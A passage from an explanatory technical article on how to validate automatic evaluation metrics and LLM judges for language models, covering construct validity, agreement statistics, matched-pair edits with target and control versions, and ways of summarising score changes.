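# Validating evaluation metrics for language models with matched pairs, ablation and adversarial replacement

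## What a metric's score is supposed to track

An evaluation metric for a language model takes a text the model produced and returns a score or a verdict. Developers rely on metrics because human reading is slow and expensive. A team that trains twenty versions of a model in a month cannot pay people to grade thousands of answers from each, so it runs a metric over the answers and compares the averages. People then use those averages to choose which version to release and which method to publish.

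The oldest metrics still in common use, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and short word sequences that the model's text shares with a reference, usually a text that a person wrote for the same input. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words instead, so a synonym earns partial credit. Learned scorers, such as BLEURT, are models trained on texts that people have rated to predict the rating of a new text. To use an LLM judge, evaluators instead write instructions that prompt a large language model (LLM) to score an output or choose between two.

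A composite metric combines several scores into one, either sub-scores for separate qualities or scores from different kinds of metric. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the yearly machine-translation competition WMT, uses a composite of the second kind. For most language pairs, it combines two LLM judges, two learned scorers that need a reference translation and one that does not. The organisers hoped that the different types would have different weaknesses.

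A metric of any type comes with a claim that its score measures some quality, such as factual accuracy or harmfulness. That quality is called the construct. A construct can't be measured directly from a text, so the claim needs testing.

Factual accuracy is one construct that a metric might be meant to track. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) changes one name in the sentence "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to get "Kate is the director of Titanic". The first sentence is the case, the original item from which a tester makes edited versions. The two sentences form a matched pair because they differ in one factor, and that factor bears on the construct. Five of the six words are the same, so a metric that only counts words shared with the original gives the false sentence 83%. That score is a reasonable measure of wording but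 useless here as a measure of factual accuracy, because the one changed word made the sentence false.

### Construct validity

Psychologists and educational testers met this problem long before anyone scored a chatbot. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl coined the term construct validity in 1955 for the degree to which test scores reflect the quality the test is meant to measure. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, carried the testers' tools over to text metrics. They start from classical test theory, which treats an observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences:

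reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

Averaging over more measurements reduces random error, which lowers a metric's reliability, but it does not reduce systematic error, which makes a metric invalid.

A metric can give repeatable scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model rate 348 submissions from organisations and citizens to the European Commission's consultation on AI for how much concern they expressed about safety, rights and explainability. Five separate runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99. The same respondents had also answered survey questions on the same three concerns, but the model's ratings correlated with those answers at only 0.03 to 0.18. Part of the gap arises because the prompt asked whether a text talked about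 safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. A trade association writing for regulators may stress a risk that does not much worry it. The survey is also an imperfect measure of concern. Even so, the near-perfect repeatability did not prove that the model's scores measured concern.

Testers look for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct. For example, a metric of factual accuracy should rank texts much as careful fact-checkers do. Testers also look for discriminant evidence (Xiao and colleagues write "divergent"), which is the lack of strong agreement between measures of different constructs. If the accuracy metric agrees just as well with ratings of fluency, it may be measuring fluency instead.

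Xiao and colleagues looked for both in a set of 1,700 machine-written news summaries from 17 models, which three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One of the metrics they examined was G-Eval, an LLM judge, run on GPT-4 with a prompt about coherence. Its scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings and at 0.75 with their ratings for both fluency and relevance. The difference between 0.65 and 0.75 means little with only 17 models to rank, but the pattern gives no sign that G-Eval was measuring coherence in particular. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges, cites other work in which LLM judges conflated fluency and relevance.

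Even trained human raters may have scored one general impression twice instead of judging coherence and relevance separately. A single expert's ratings of the two qualities correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the 0.69 to 0.81 between different experts rating the same quality.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually validate a metric with one kind of convergent evidence. They collect outputs from real systems, ask people to rate them, run the metric on the same outputs and report how well its scores agree with the human ratings.

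For yes-or-no labels, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the chance agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators and an LLM judge labelled whether responses broke given rules. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time. Chance would have produced roughly 54% agreement, so kappa is 0.71. The annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, a kappa of 0.76.

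It is good current practice to compare a metric's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes this comparison with five experts and three judges, and on every dimension the judge's kappa (0.77 to 0.84) falls within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users rate language models, treats human agreement as the practical ceiling for an automatic scorer.

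The highest correlation a metric can reach with a human rater is somewhat higher than the correlation between two raters. Under classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two equally reliable raters correlate at 0.64, each has a reliability of 0.64, and a flawless metric could correlate with either of them at √0.64 = 0.8. A judge that matches the human–human figure has done as well as another rater, but may still fall well short of the best possible score.

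For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that the metric and humans order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Researchers can compute it over single outputs or whole systems, and the choice can change which metrics do best. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition between metrics, scores its entrants at both levels. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking systems, while older reference-based metrics beat them on individual segments of text.

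Agreement testing deserves its reputation because it uses outputs from real systems, with errors in their natural mixture and proportions. It needs no artificial edits, so nobody has to guess in advance which mistakes matter or argue that an edit changed only what it was meant to change. A metric that disagrees badly with careful raters has a serious problem, whatever its other strengths. But agreement results don't generalize well. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found judges' reliability varied considerably with the dataset, the property under evaluation and the judge model. Even in the setting where it was measured, high agreement leaves two questions open.

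### Which quality the agreement reflects

Human ratings of overall quality combine several qualities that don't necessarily correlate. Sai and colleagues collected existing human ratings for six tasks: translation, summarisation, dialogue, question generation, image captioning and turning data into text. Within each task, they correlated the scores for different criteria. Most correlations were moderate (0.3 to 0.5) or low (under 0.3). The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue partner was. Translation was the exception, where earlier work found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy.

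Suppose that raters form their overall score by averaging fluency and accuracy, which are uncorrelated and have equal spread. A metric that measures fluency perfectly but doesn't measure accuracy at all then has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the overall score. Many researchers would publish that number as a success, even though the metric's correlation with accuracy is zero.

The obvious remedy is to have people rate each criterion separately. When Sai and colleagues compared 25 metrics with such ratings, 228 of 271 correlations between a metric and a criterion fell below 0.3, and only two exceeded 0.5. Those metrics predate LLM judges, so the figures are dated, but the problem remains. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, an LLM judge's overall scores correlated with human ones at 0.84. The judge and the raters also marked which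 listed faults they saw in each scenario, and their agreement on those had an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 tends to be low for rare labels, which may explain part of the gap. Still, two graders who give the same score for different reasons will disagree on outputs where those reasons lead to different scores.

Separate ratings also help less when the qualities are themselves correlated, as they are in essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that individual human raters' scores for different traits of an essay correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, and LLM judges' scores at 0.48 to 0.79. It attributes most of this to real links between the abilities, since people who organise an essay well also tend to write good sentences. On such essays, a metric of sentence quality will agree with ratings of organisation, and collecting more ratings will not separate the two.

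A metric may agree with a dataset's labels because it tracks a feature other than quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors given only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### When the systems are close

The range of systems to include in the test is also an open question. Xu, Gaur and colleagues examined it for popular automatic evaluators in *The Progress Illusion* (2025). One of these, AlpacaEval, uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, and reports the percentage of wins. Its developers, like those of most other evaluators, validated it against Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Xu and colleagues first computed Kendall's τ between each evaluator's ranking and the Arena's over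 all pairs of models. Then they kept only the pairs whose scores on the evaluator differed by less than a small margin, set near the improvement that recent papers typically report.

| Evaluator | τ, all pairs | Margin (points) | τ, pairs within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 |
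| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 |

Ignoring ties, the first row means that the evaluator and the voters ordered about 93% of all pairs the same way, but only about 60% of the close ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The reliability formula predicts the fall between the two columns even though the judge has not become worse. With an error variance of 1, reliability is 9/10 if the systems' true scores have a variance of 9, but only 1/2 if the systems are closer together and the variance is 1. Some of the drop also comes from the human votes, which are noisy too when models are nearly equal, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge recent doubts about the Arena's rankings. None of this justifies the usual practice, because developers mostly compare similar models, such as two trained from the same base model with different recipes.

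*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) puts the noise floor of several judged benchmarks at 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale. The median improvement in the published results it collected was 0.28 points, which is below that range. Among ten current frontier models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four item sets.

The test also gives weaker evidence that a metric measures the construct when the systems vary widely in ability. Strong models tend to beat weak ones at nearly everything, so a metric can rank them correctly by measuring almost any feature that improves with general ability.

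### What researchers check in practice

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed how researchers validate such measurements in a neighbouring field, where they prompt language models to label texts for qualities like sentiment or ideology. In eight leading journals they found 27 papers with 50 such measurement tasks. Convergent evidence, meaning comparison with an accepted measure, appeared in 38 of the tasks. Eight tasks had no validation at all, and 28 of the other 42 relied on a single kind of evidence. Some comparisons also relied on few human labels, which in one case covered 50 of 68,000 posts. This is a small sample from one area of research, and developers of AI benchmarks may do better or worse, but the papers come from leading journals in fields that have debated construct validity for decades.

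Desai and colleagues also sketch a discriminant check for a model that labels whether survey respondents feel unsafe in their neighbourhood. They propose testing it on responses that are negative about the neighbourhood but raise no safety concern. A model that had learned to detect general discontent instead would flag these responses. The texts have to be chosen deliberately, because complaints and fear will often appear together in an ordinary sample.

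A matched pair consists of two texts meant to differ only in the construct, the quality the metric is supposed to measure, so comparing their scores can show whether the metric responds to the construct itself. Ablation removes one part of a metric, or of the material it receives, and can show which part produces the agreement with human raters. Adversarial replacement swaps a good output for a worthless one with the right surface features to test whether a text that lacks the construct altogether still earns a high score.

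## Building pairs that differ in one factor

To build a matched pair, a tester chooses the factor to vary, writes an edit that varies it, checks that the edit changed nothing else, and establishes which version is better. Writing the edit is usually the easiest step.

The construct Chen and colleagues study is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence allows. They start with sentences that match their evidence, like "The method may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim cover more situations, which they call a change of scope. Deleting "may" keeps the same coverage but makes the claim more definite, which they call a change of strength. Making the sentence more formal should change neither scope nor strength.

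### Target and control edits

Widening the claim or making it more definite is a target edit, because a correct grader would then give a different verdict. The change of register is a control edit, because the correct verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues write y\*(x, c) for the correct verdict on a text x under a criterion c. If T(x) is the text after the edit, then:

- target edit: y\*(T(x), c) ≠ y\*(x, c)
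- control edit: y\*(T(x), c) = y\*(x, c)

A script cannot separate target edits from control edits by counting changed words, because replacing "some" with "all" can be a target edit and rewriting a whole paragraph can be a control edit.

Whether an edit is a control or a target depends on the criterion. A more formal register is a control edit for a metric of overclaiming and a target edit for a metric of tone. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a collection of test pairs for translation metrics, gives an example where the class also depends on the source text. "The manager fired the female baker" and "The manager fired the male baker" differ in one word. The sentence with "female" is the accurate one if the German source has the feminine "Bäckerin", and the sentence with "male" is if the source has the masculine "Bäcker". For a metric of fluency, the same edit is a control because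 both sentences are equally good English.

Control edits are easy to confuse with target edits, even with a definition. Chen and colleagues originally listed adding hedges among their controls, as a form of padding. They removed it when they noticed that a hedge changes how strongly the writer commits to a claim, which made it a target edit.

### Templates, rewriting models and human editors

The easiest way to make edits is with a template, a rule that a program applies to any sentence that has the words or structure it needs. Sai and colleagues wrote 34 templates by hand for 18 criteria. One jumbles word order to damage fluency, so "We play badminton every evening" becomes "We badminton every evening play". Another inserts a negation to damage the accuracy of a translation. Their control templates swap in synonyms or contractions, or write numerals as words.

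Templates take no account of context, though. One template for image captions drops nouns to make the caption less thorough. It turns "A small boy playing with a red ball" into "A small playing with a red", which is less thorough but also ungrammatical, so a metric that responds only to grammar would pass the test. The human standard is coarse as well. Fifteen annotators scored from 0 to 10 how much each template damages a sentence, and Sai and colleagues used the average for every sentence the template produced. But dropping words can do much more damage in some sentences than in others. Their example for translation turns "I was being followed" into "I followed", which makes the speaker the follower.

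In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) put far more labour into each pair. They took 100 sentences from each of ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate, and checked and corrected the translations by hand. They then applied 35 kinds of edit to these translations, producing about 31,000 pairs. Software made most of the edits by rule or with suggestions from GPT-3, and people corrected the results. The researchers and hired freelancers made the harder edits by hand. Replacing "church" with the vaguer "building", for example, requires knowing that a more precise word exists. They also kept the errors plausible, so a wrong number for a month stays between 1 and 12.

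Some edits in DEMETR still change two things, such as deleting the subject of a sentence, which removes information and breaks the grammar. Karpinska and colleagues put these edits in a separate "mixed" category. They also label each kind of edit as minor, major or critical. Severity matters when choosing edits. In *CTest-Metric* (2026), a test of metrics for reports on CT scans, the metrics behaved similarly when a report contained very little error and diverged when it contained many errors. With many errors, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, while GREEN, a metric made for radiology reports, fell by 0.61.

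ACES is broader, with 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of problem and 146 language pairs. Some of its constructions make two tests from one pair of translations. Amrhein and colleagues delete a phrase from a source sentence and have a translation model translate both versions. They keep the translations only if deleting a stretch of the longer one produces the shorter one exactly. The shorter translation then serves as an omission error for the full source, and the longer one as an addition error for the shortened source, with the reference shortened to match.

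Many testers now ask a language model to write the edit, since a model can pick an error that fits the passage. *FormalRx* (2026) did this for mathematical statements translated into a formal language that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 70,000 faulty versions from 17,000 correct pairs of an ordinary statement and its formal version, choosing errors that could apply to each statement from a fixed list. Discarding versions that no longer compiled left 56,000, and a second model's check of the error labels left 52,521, which is still far more than human editors could have written.

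### Editing the model instead of the text

Some metrics score the relation between a text and the model that wrote it. A faithfulness metric, for instance, should score a model's explanation of its answer highly only if the explanation reflects how the model reached that answer. Rewording an explanation can't produce a pair whose correct scores are known, because nobody knows how the model reached its answer.

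Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get around this by editing the model. They give one copy the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. When someone asks whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is then faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other. Zaman and Srivastava score a metric F by its diagnosticity, the share of n such pairs in which it ranks the faithful explanation higher:

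D(F) = (1/n) Σ 1[F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)]

Only one of the seven metrics tested scored above chance (0.5) for every task and model. This metric checks whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased, and its difference from chance was statistically significant in only five of the eight combinations of task and model.

The answers are known only if the edit worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the model by putting the new fact in its prompt. They checked whether this worked using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The explanation that matches the new fact should have the lower perplexity. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but it did less than half the time on an analogy task that changed which cities were capitals, probably because the prompt conflicted with widely known facts. On the analogy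 task, one metric, CC-SHAP, scored 0.35 with one model and 0.90 with the other when the explanation came after the answer. This difference may have little to do with the metric, because the labels on that task are so unreliable.

### How edits go wrong

Automatic tools that are meant to edit a text without changing its meaning often change it. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumorn and colleagues (2022) ran three word-swapping tools on machine translations. Such tools look for swaps that keep the meaning but change the metric's score, so each success is supposed to expose a flaw in the metric. Three of the researchers judged 240 of these successes and found that, on average, only about 9% left the translation as accurate as before. One tool had turned "several hours a day" into "several calendar a dag". A metric that lowers its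 score for that swap is working correctly, but the tool would still count the swap as a success.

These tools keep only the swaps that move the score, and the easiest way to move a score is to ruin the sentence, so the 9% is not a general failure rate for synonym swaps. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't let the metric under test help select the edits.

A fault in the generator can spoil an entire set while the statistics look excellent. In one such case, described in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had a language model write a true and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, then measured how often LLM judges picked the true one. One judge, GLM, picked it 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. A first run with 50 items had shown the same pattern. When a different model wrote the answers, GLM's accuracy was 100%,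 which looked like an interaction between the judge and the model writing the answers.

The real cause was a five-token limit that Ballı had set on the judges' output (a token is a word or a piece of one). Five tokens are enough to answer "A" or "B", but one of the two writing models ran through the same code and got the same limit. When Ballı finally read that model's false answers, 81% were conversational openers cut off partway, such as "Of course, …", 12% were copies of the true answer, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens for writing, GLM's accuracy on that model's answers was 100% too. Replication had not helped because the larger sample was made up of items broken by the same limit.

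Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 generated items from each condition before computing any statistic. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number n that a person must read to see at least one faulty item with probability C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Finding at least one example of a fault with 99% confidence requires reading 13 items if the fault affects 30% of them, and 44 if it affects 10%. Someone who reads only 15 items will miss the 10% fault about one time in five. The advice is therefore better for catching widespread faults than moderate contamination.

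Edits made by rule allow a simpler check. Ballı wrote a program to change a number in each of 50 sentences and made it silently skip 20 of them. Comparing each edited sentence with its original, character by character, caught all 20. This comparison shows whether the text changed, but not whether the edit changed the right thing and nothing else.

### Letting people decide which version is better

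The protocol of Chen and colleagues is a good one to copy, partly because they report in detail where it failed. It has four stages:

1. A model from one family writes the edit, with instructions to change one thing and keep the length within 10%.
2. A model from a second family checks that the facts are the same, that the edit changed the requested feature, that the register is comparable and that neither sentence refers to its source.
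3. Three people decide whether either sentence claims more than the evidence supports.
4. Models from other families act as the judges under test.

The separation prevents any model family from grading its own output. About 24% of the generated pairs failed before reaching the annotators, mostly because of their length.

The annotators saw the two sentences in random order beside the evidence. They did not know which was the original or what the edit was supposed to do. They could answer that sentence A overclaims, sentence B overclaims, neither does, or they couldn't tell, and they had to quote the words that made the claim too strong. Target and control pairs were mixed, because anyone who recognised a batch of controls would know the expected answer. The instructions also had to explain that deleting words can strengthen a claim. "M reduces noise" is a stronger claim than "results suggest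 M may reduce noise", but an annotator who looks only for added content will judge the two equal.

In an earlier version, Chen and colleagues partly left this decision to a model, which is cheaper. They kept a target edit only if a checking model agreed that it made the claim bigger. The model rejected 12 out of 12 valid strength edits, and each time it wrote a note that described the change but dismissed it as unimportant. A filter like that keeps only the edits that a model can already detect, so every judge tested on the remaining pairs looks better than it should. FormalRx may have the same problem, because a second model decides which errors stay.

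All three annotators labelled all 478 pairs, and any two agreed on 85% of them on average. Before collecting the labels, Chen and colleagues decided to exclude any kind of edit with agreement below 75%. They used raw agreement because kappa can be low despite high agreement when the same answer is nearly always right. For changes of register, the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.32. A pair entered the final set if its kind of edit met the 75% threshold and most annotators gave the intended answer.

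| Edit | Class | Annotated | Agreement | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another domain | target (scope) | 25 | 0.973 | 25 |
| Widen the population | target (scope) | 42 | 0.857 | 34 |
| Strengthen a quantifier | target (scope) | 32 | 0.958 | 31 |
| Turn one observation into a standing property | target (scope) | 45 | 0.852 | 26 |
| Remove a condition | target (strength) | 35 | 0.867 | 33 |
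| Remove a hedge | target (strength) | 58 | 0.851 | 48 |
| Add an intensifier | target (strength) | 51 | 0.948 | 49 |
| Change the format | control | 20 | 1.000 | 20 |
| Change the register | control | 55 | 0.976 | 54 |
| Reorder the clauses | control | 23 | 0.971 | 22 |
| Pad with extra words | control | 59 | 0.689 | 0 |
| Elaborate on something already named | control | 33 | 0.404 | 0 |

In total, 246 of 288 target pairs (harmful edits) survived, but only 96 of 190 control pairs (harmless edits) did. Almost all the lost control pairs were of the two kinds that add length; of the other three kinds, 96 of 98 survived. High agreement did not guarantee usable pairs. Annotators agreed well about edits meant to turn one observation into a standing property, but they often agreed that the claim had not grown. Only 26 of these 45 pairs were usable, because the generating model often failed to make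 the intended edit, not because the definition was faulty.

The length edits failed because the generating model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known" and "in practice", which look like filler but add claims that the evidence never stated. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 pairs, most annotators thought one sentence claimed more than the other. Chen and colleagues revised the prompt three times without fixing this. They then listed such phrases and had a program reject any pair in which the edit changed one of them. The figure was 10.9% in a new batch of 46. Ballı's character-by-character comparison would have passed all the padded sentences, because they differed from the originals.

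Agreement on these edits was still low, at 0.601 before the filter and 0.572 after it. One annotator held that describing a thing more precisely changes the claim, as when "aerosols" becomes "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". That annotator marked 32 of the 46 new pairs as different, while the other two almost never did. The instructions hadn't covered the question, and Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of edit instead of ruling on it afterwards. That was the right decision, but it left the final set with no control edit that tests for response length, one of the best-known surface features that sway LLM judges.

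Few teams will have three blinded annotators review every pair. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes a procedure that takes less work. Its open-source software uses a language model to rewrite outputs so that the correct label flips, and also produces control versions with a different layout, wording or length. A reviewer sees the original and the edited version and can accept, change or reject each item.

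How much the reviewer has to correct depends on the material. In ten cases from each of three benchmarks, Dev and colleagues changed none of the generated edits. But on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests, they had to correct 14 of 16 transcripts that the software had tried to make worse and only 2 of 16 that it had tried to make better. They attribute this mainly to the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that wrote the edits. This makes metrics of harmfulness harder to test, because the model used to write harmful examples may have been trained to avoid writing them.

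The clean record on the other three benchmarks is only partly reassuring. The software's longer versions contain additional explanation, and Chen and colleagues' annotators disagreed about edits that added material. Reviewers who know the purpose of an edit are also more likely to agree that it achieves that purpose. Extra explanation may not matter when a benchmark measures harmfulness. But one of the three benchmarks grades student essays, and changing an essay's length may well change the grade it deserves.

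### Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

All these errors were inserted on purpose, and real systems may fail in other ways. People who build such sets largely accept this. Ballı grants that errors made by rule can be unnatural and cover only the types their author thought of. Amrhein and colleagues note that inserting an error into a perfect reference limits the test to texts with a single error, so in many of their pairs the better translation also has faults. They also use an existing collection in which annotators had marked pronoun translations from 16 competing systems as good or bad.

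Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, compare artificial damage with real outputs more directly. They had language models damage reference texts at six levels, from a plain paraphrase to severe fabrication. They measured how well each of seven metrics, in various configurations, tracked the level of damage, and how well it tracked human ratings of real outputs. If artificial damage is a good substitute, the metrics that do well on one test should do well on the other.

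For questions and answers in Czech and Slovak, the two sets of results correlated at 0.77 to 0.96. For translation from English to Czech, the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.49. For news summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model had damaged the text. The results for translation from Czech to Ukrainian seemed to agree very well, but partly because ROUGE discarded the Cyrillic letters and scored badly on both tests. Eigler and colleagues suggest that English–Czech systems are all so good that it is hard to rank metrics on their outputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations for English–Icelandic were about the same, even though they describe those outputs as more varied.

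Zaman and Srivastava found more favourable evidence. They wrote most of their explanations from a pattern, then repeated the test with explanations that the edited models wrote themselves. The metrics' scores in the two versions correlated at 0.90 to 0.99, although two metrics that scored near zero throughout the main experiments may account for part of this. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the artificial errors included 95% to 99% of the mistakes that three models actually made in multiplication, but training on those errors did not teach the models to correct themselves. This result concerns training rather than metrics, and multiplication offers fewer ways to go wrong than a news summary does, but it suggests that artificial errors can match real ones in content and still differ in some way that matters.

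How much the objection matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Artificial pairs can't show how often a metric will be wrong in use, because that depends on which errors real systems make and how often. They are better suited to testing whether a metric responds to one factor. If a judge gives a natural-sounding claim the same score after its hedge is removed, it will probably do the same when a real system drops the hedge. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since an artificial error may be easier to detect than a real one, especially if the edit left broken grammar or an odd word.

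A tester who has real outputs with known errors can also make a pair by having a person correct one error and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The worse text in the pair then contains an error that a system really made.

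## Measuring whether the score moves when it should

A tester with matched pairs runs the metric on both versions of each case. The tester can then summarise the scores in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same results.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by clinicians, and picked one criterion for each. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each answer separately. An ideal judge would always pass the first answer and fail the second. Qwen did so in 186 of the 493 valid pairs (37.7%). It did the reverse in 88 pairs (17.8%), passed both answers in 107 and failed both in 112.

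### Four summaries of the same pairs

Let f(x) be the score of the better version and f(x′) the score of the worse one, so that each pair has a signed difference d = f(x) − f(x′). With a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, Qwen's verdicts give these results:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed difference | average of d | 0.20 |
| Share ordered correctly | share of pairs with d > 0, plus half the share with d = 0 | 0.60 |
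| Flip rate | share of pairs in which the verdict changes | 0.56 |
| Standardised mean difference | average of d, divided by the standard deviation of d | 0.28 |

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the mean signed difference is the gap between two pass rates. Qwen, for example, passed 59% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. On a graded scale, the mean doesn't show how the change is spread over the pairs. An average drop of one point could mean that every score fell by one point, or that a fifth of them fell by five points and the rest did not change.

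The share of pairs ordered correctly doesn't show how much the score changes. A metric that lowers its score by only 0.001 for every error gets a perfect 1.0. The result also depends heavily on the rule for ties, which are common when a judge has few scores to choose from. Qwen gets 0.60 if ties earn half credit, 0.38 if they count as wrong, and 0.68 if the tester drops them. Half credit is a sensible default because it gives a metric whose score never changes 0.5, the same as guessing, but a tester should also report the share of ties.

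The flip rate counts changes in either direction. Qwen changed its verdict in 56% of the pairs, but almost a third of those changes were in the wrong direction. A judge that picked its verdicts at random would flip in the right and wrong directions equally often, so many of the 186 correct reversals could be luck.

The standardised mean difference lets a tester compare metrics that use different units, but its value can depend heavily on which standard deviation is used. Some people divide by the standard deviation of the differences, as in the table, and others by σ, the standard deviation of the scores across cases. If both versions' scores have the same spread and correlate at ρ, the standard deviation of the differences is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Two texts that differ in one word usually get similar scores, so ρ is usually high. At ρ = 0.98, dividing by the standard deviation of the differences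 gives a result five times as large as dividing by σ. However, dividing by σ makes a metric look less sensitive when the cases are more varied, because σ is then larger.

For most purposes, the clearest report is the three raw shares (right direction, no change, wrong direction) together with the mean difference.

The 37.7% figure is weak evidence about LLM judges in general. The judge is a small model from 2024, and an equally small model wrote the answers. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but don't report how often the checkers agreed, so some of the "violating" answers may have met the criterion. They also list a sampling temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, so the judge could give different verdicts on the same text.

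### Comparing the drop with the one people expect

These measures treat all errors alike, but a good metric should penalise a reversed meaning more than a spelling mistake. Sai and colleagues therefore compare the change in the metric's score with the change that people think the edit deserves. If p is the original output, p̂ the edited one, h the human score and f the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the deviation is

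s = (h(p̂) − h(p)) − (f(p̂) − f(p))

Suppose people think an inserted negation should lower a translation's score by 0.8, but the metric lowers it by only 0.1. Then s = −0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7. A negative s means the score dropped too little, and a positive s means it dropped too much. People see no loss of quality from a control edit, so s is the size of the metric's unwarranted drop.

Of the 25 metrics, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the best by correlation with human ratings. But their scores changed far too little when an edit to a translation inserted a negation, swapped in an antonym, or changed a name or number. They differed on other edits, such as jumbled word order, which BLEURT and MoverScore penalised but BERTScore did not. In dialogue, no metric penalised the generic reply "I'm sorry, can you repeat?".

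The formula assumes that a tenth of a point means the same on both scales, which is doubtful. Halving all of a metric's scores would change its deviations but not how it ranks any pair. Metrics like BERTScore, whose scores often fall in a narrow range, will look insensitive for this reason alone. The formula is safer for comparing edits within one metric, such as whether it penalises a negation more than a misspelling.

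### Floors, ceilings and coarse scales

A score that is already at the bottom of the scale cannot fall. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing LLM judges, therefore makes harmful edits only to outputs that the judge first passed or, on a graded scale, scored above the minimum. Similarly, a score already at the top cannot rise when an edit improves the output.

A second experiment by Bagaria and colleagues shows how much a floor can matter. They kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of 1,000 pairs with answers written by Gemma, and in 32.2% with answers written by Llama. But the judge failed 82.4% of the Gemma answers and 64.7% of the Llama answers under both versions of the criterion.

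A judge can be right to fail an answer under both versions of a criterion. If the original requires the answer to recommend a particular drug and the reversed one requires it to warn against that drug, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. The verdict has to change only if the second criterion is the exact negation of the first. The correct reversals are also hard to interpret. The judge passed eight Gemma answers under both criteria, and about seven would be expected if its two verdicts were unrelated. The experiment gives little evidence that the judge understood the reversal, but it was also poorly suited to detecting whether it did.

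Coarse scales can hide a response too. A judge that can only choose between 1, 2 and 3 may detect an error but have no suitable lower score to give. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (FBI), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then inserted 22 kinds of error, such as a wrong unit or an ignored instruction. Students reviewed every edit. The set has 1,884 target edits and 516 control edits. Judges scored each edited answer alone, compared it with the original, or scored it with the original as a reference.

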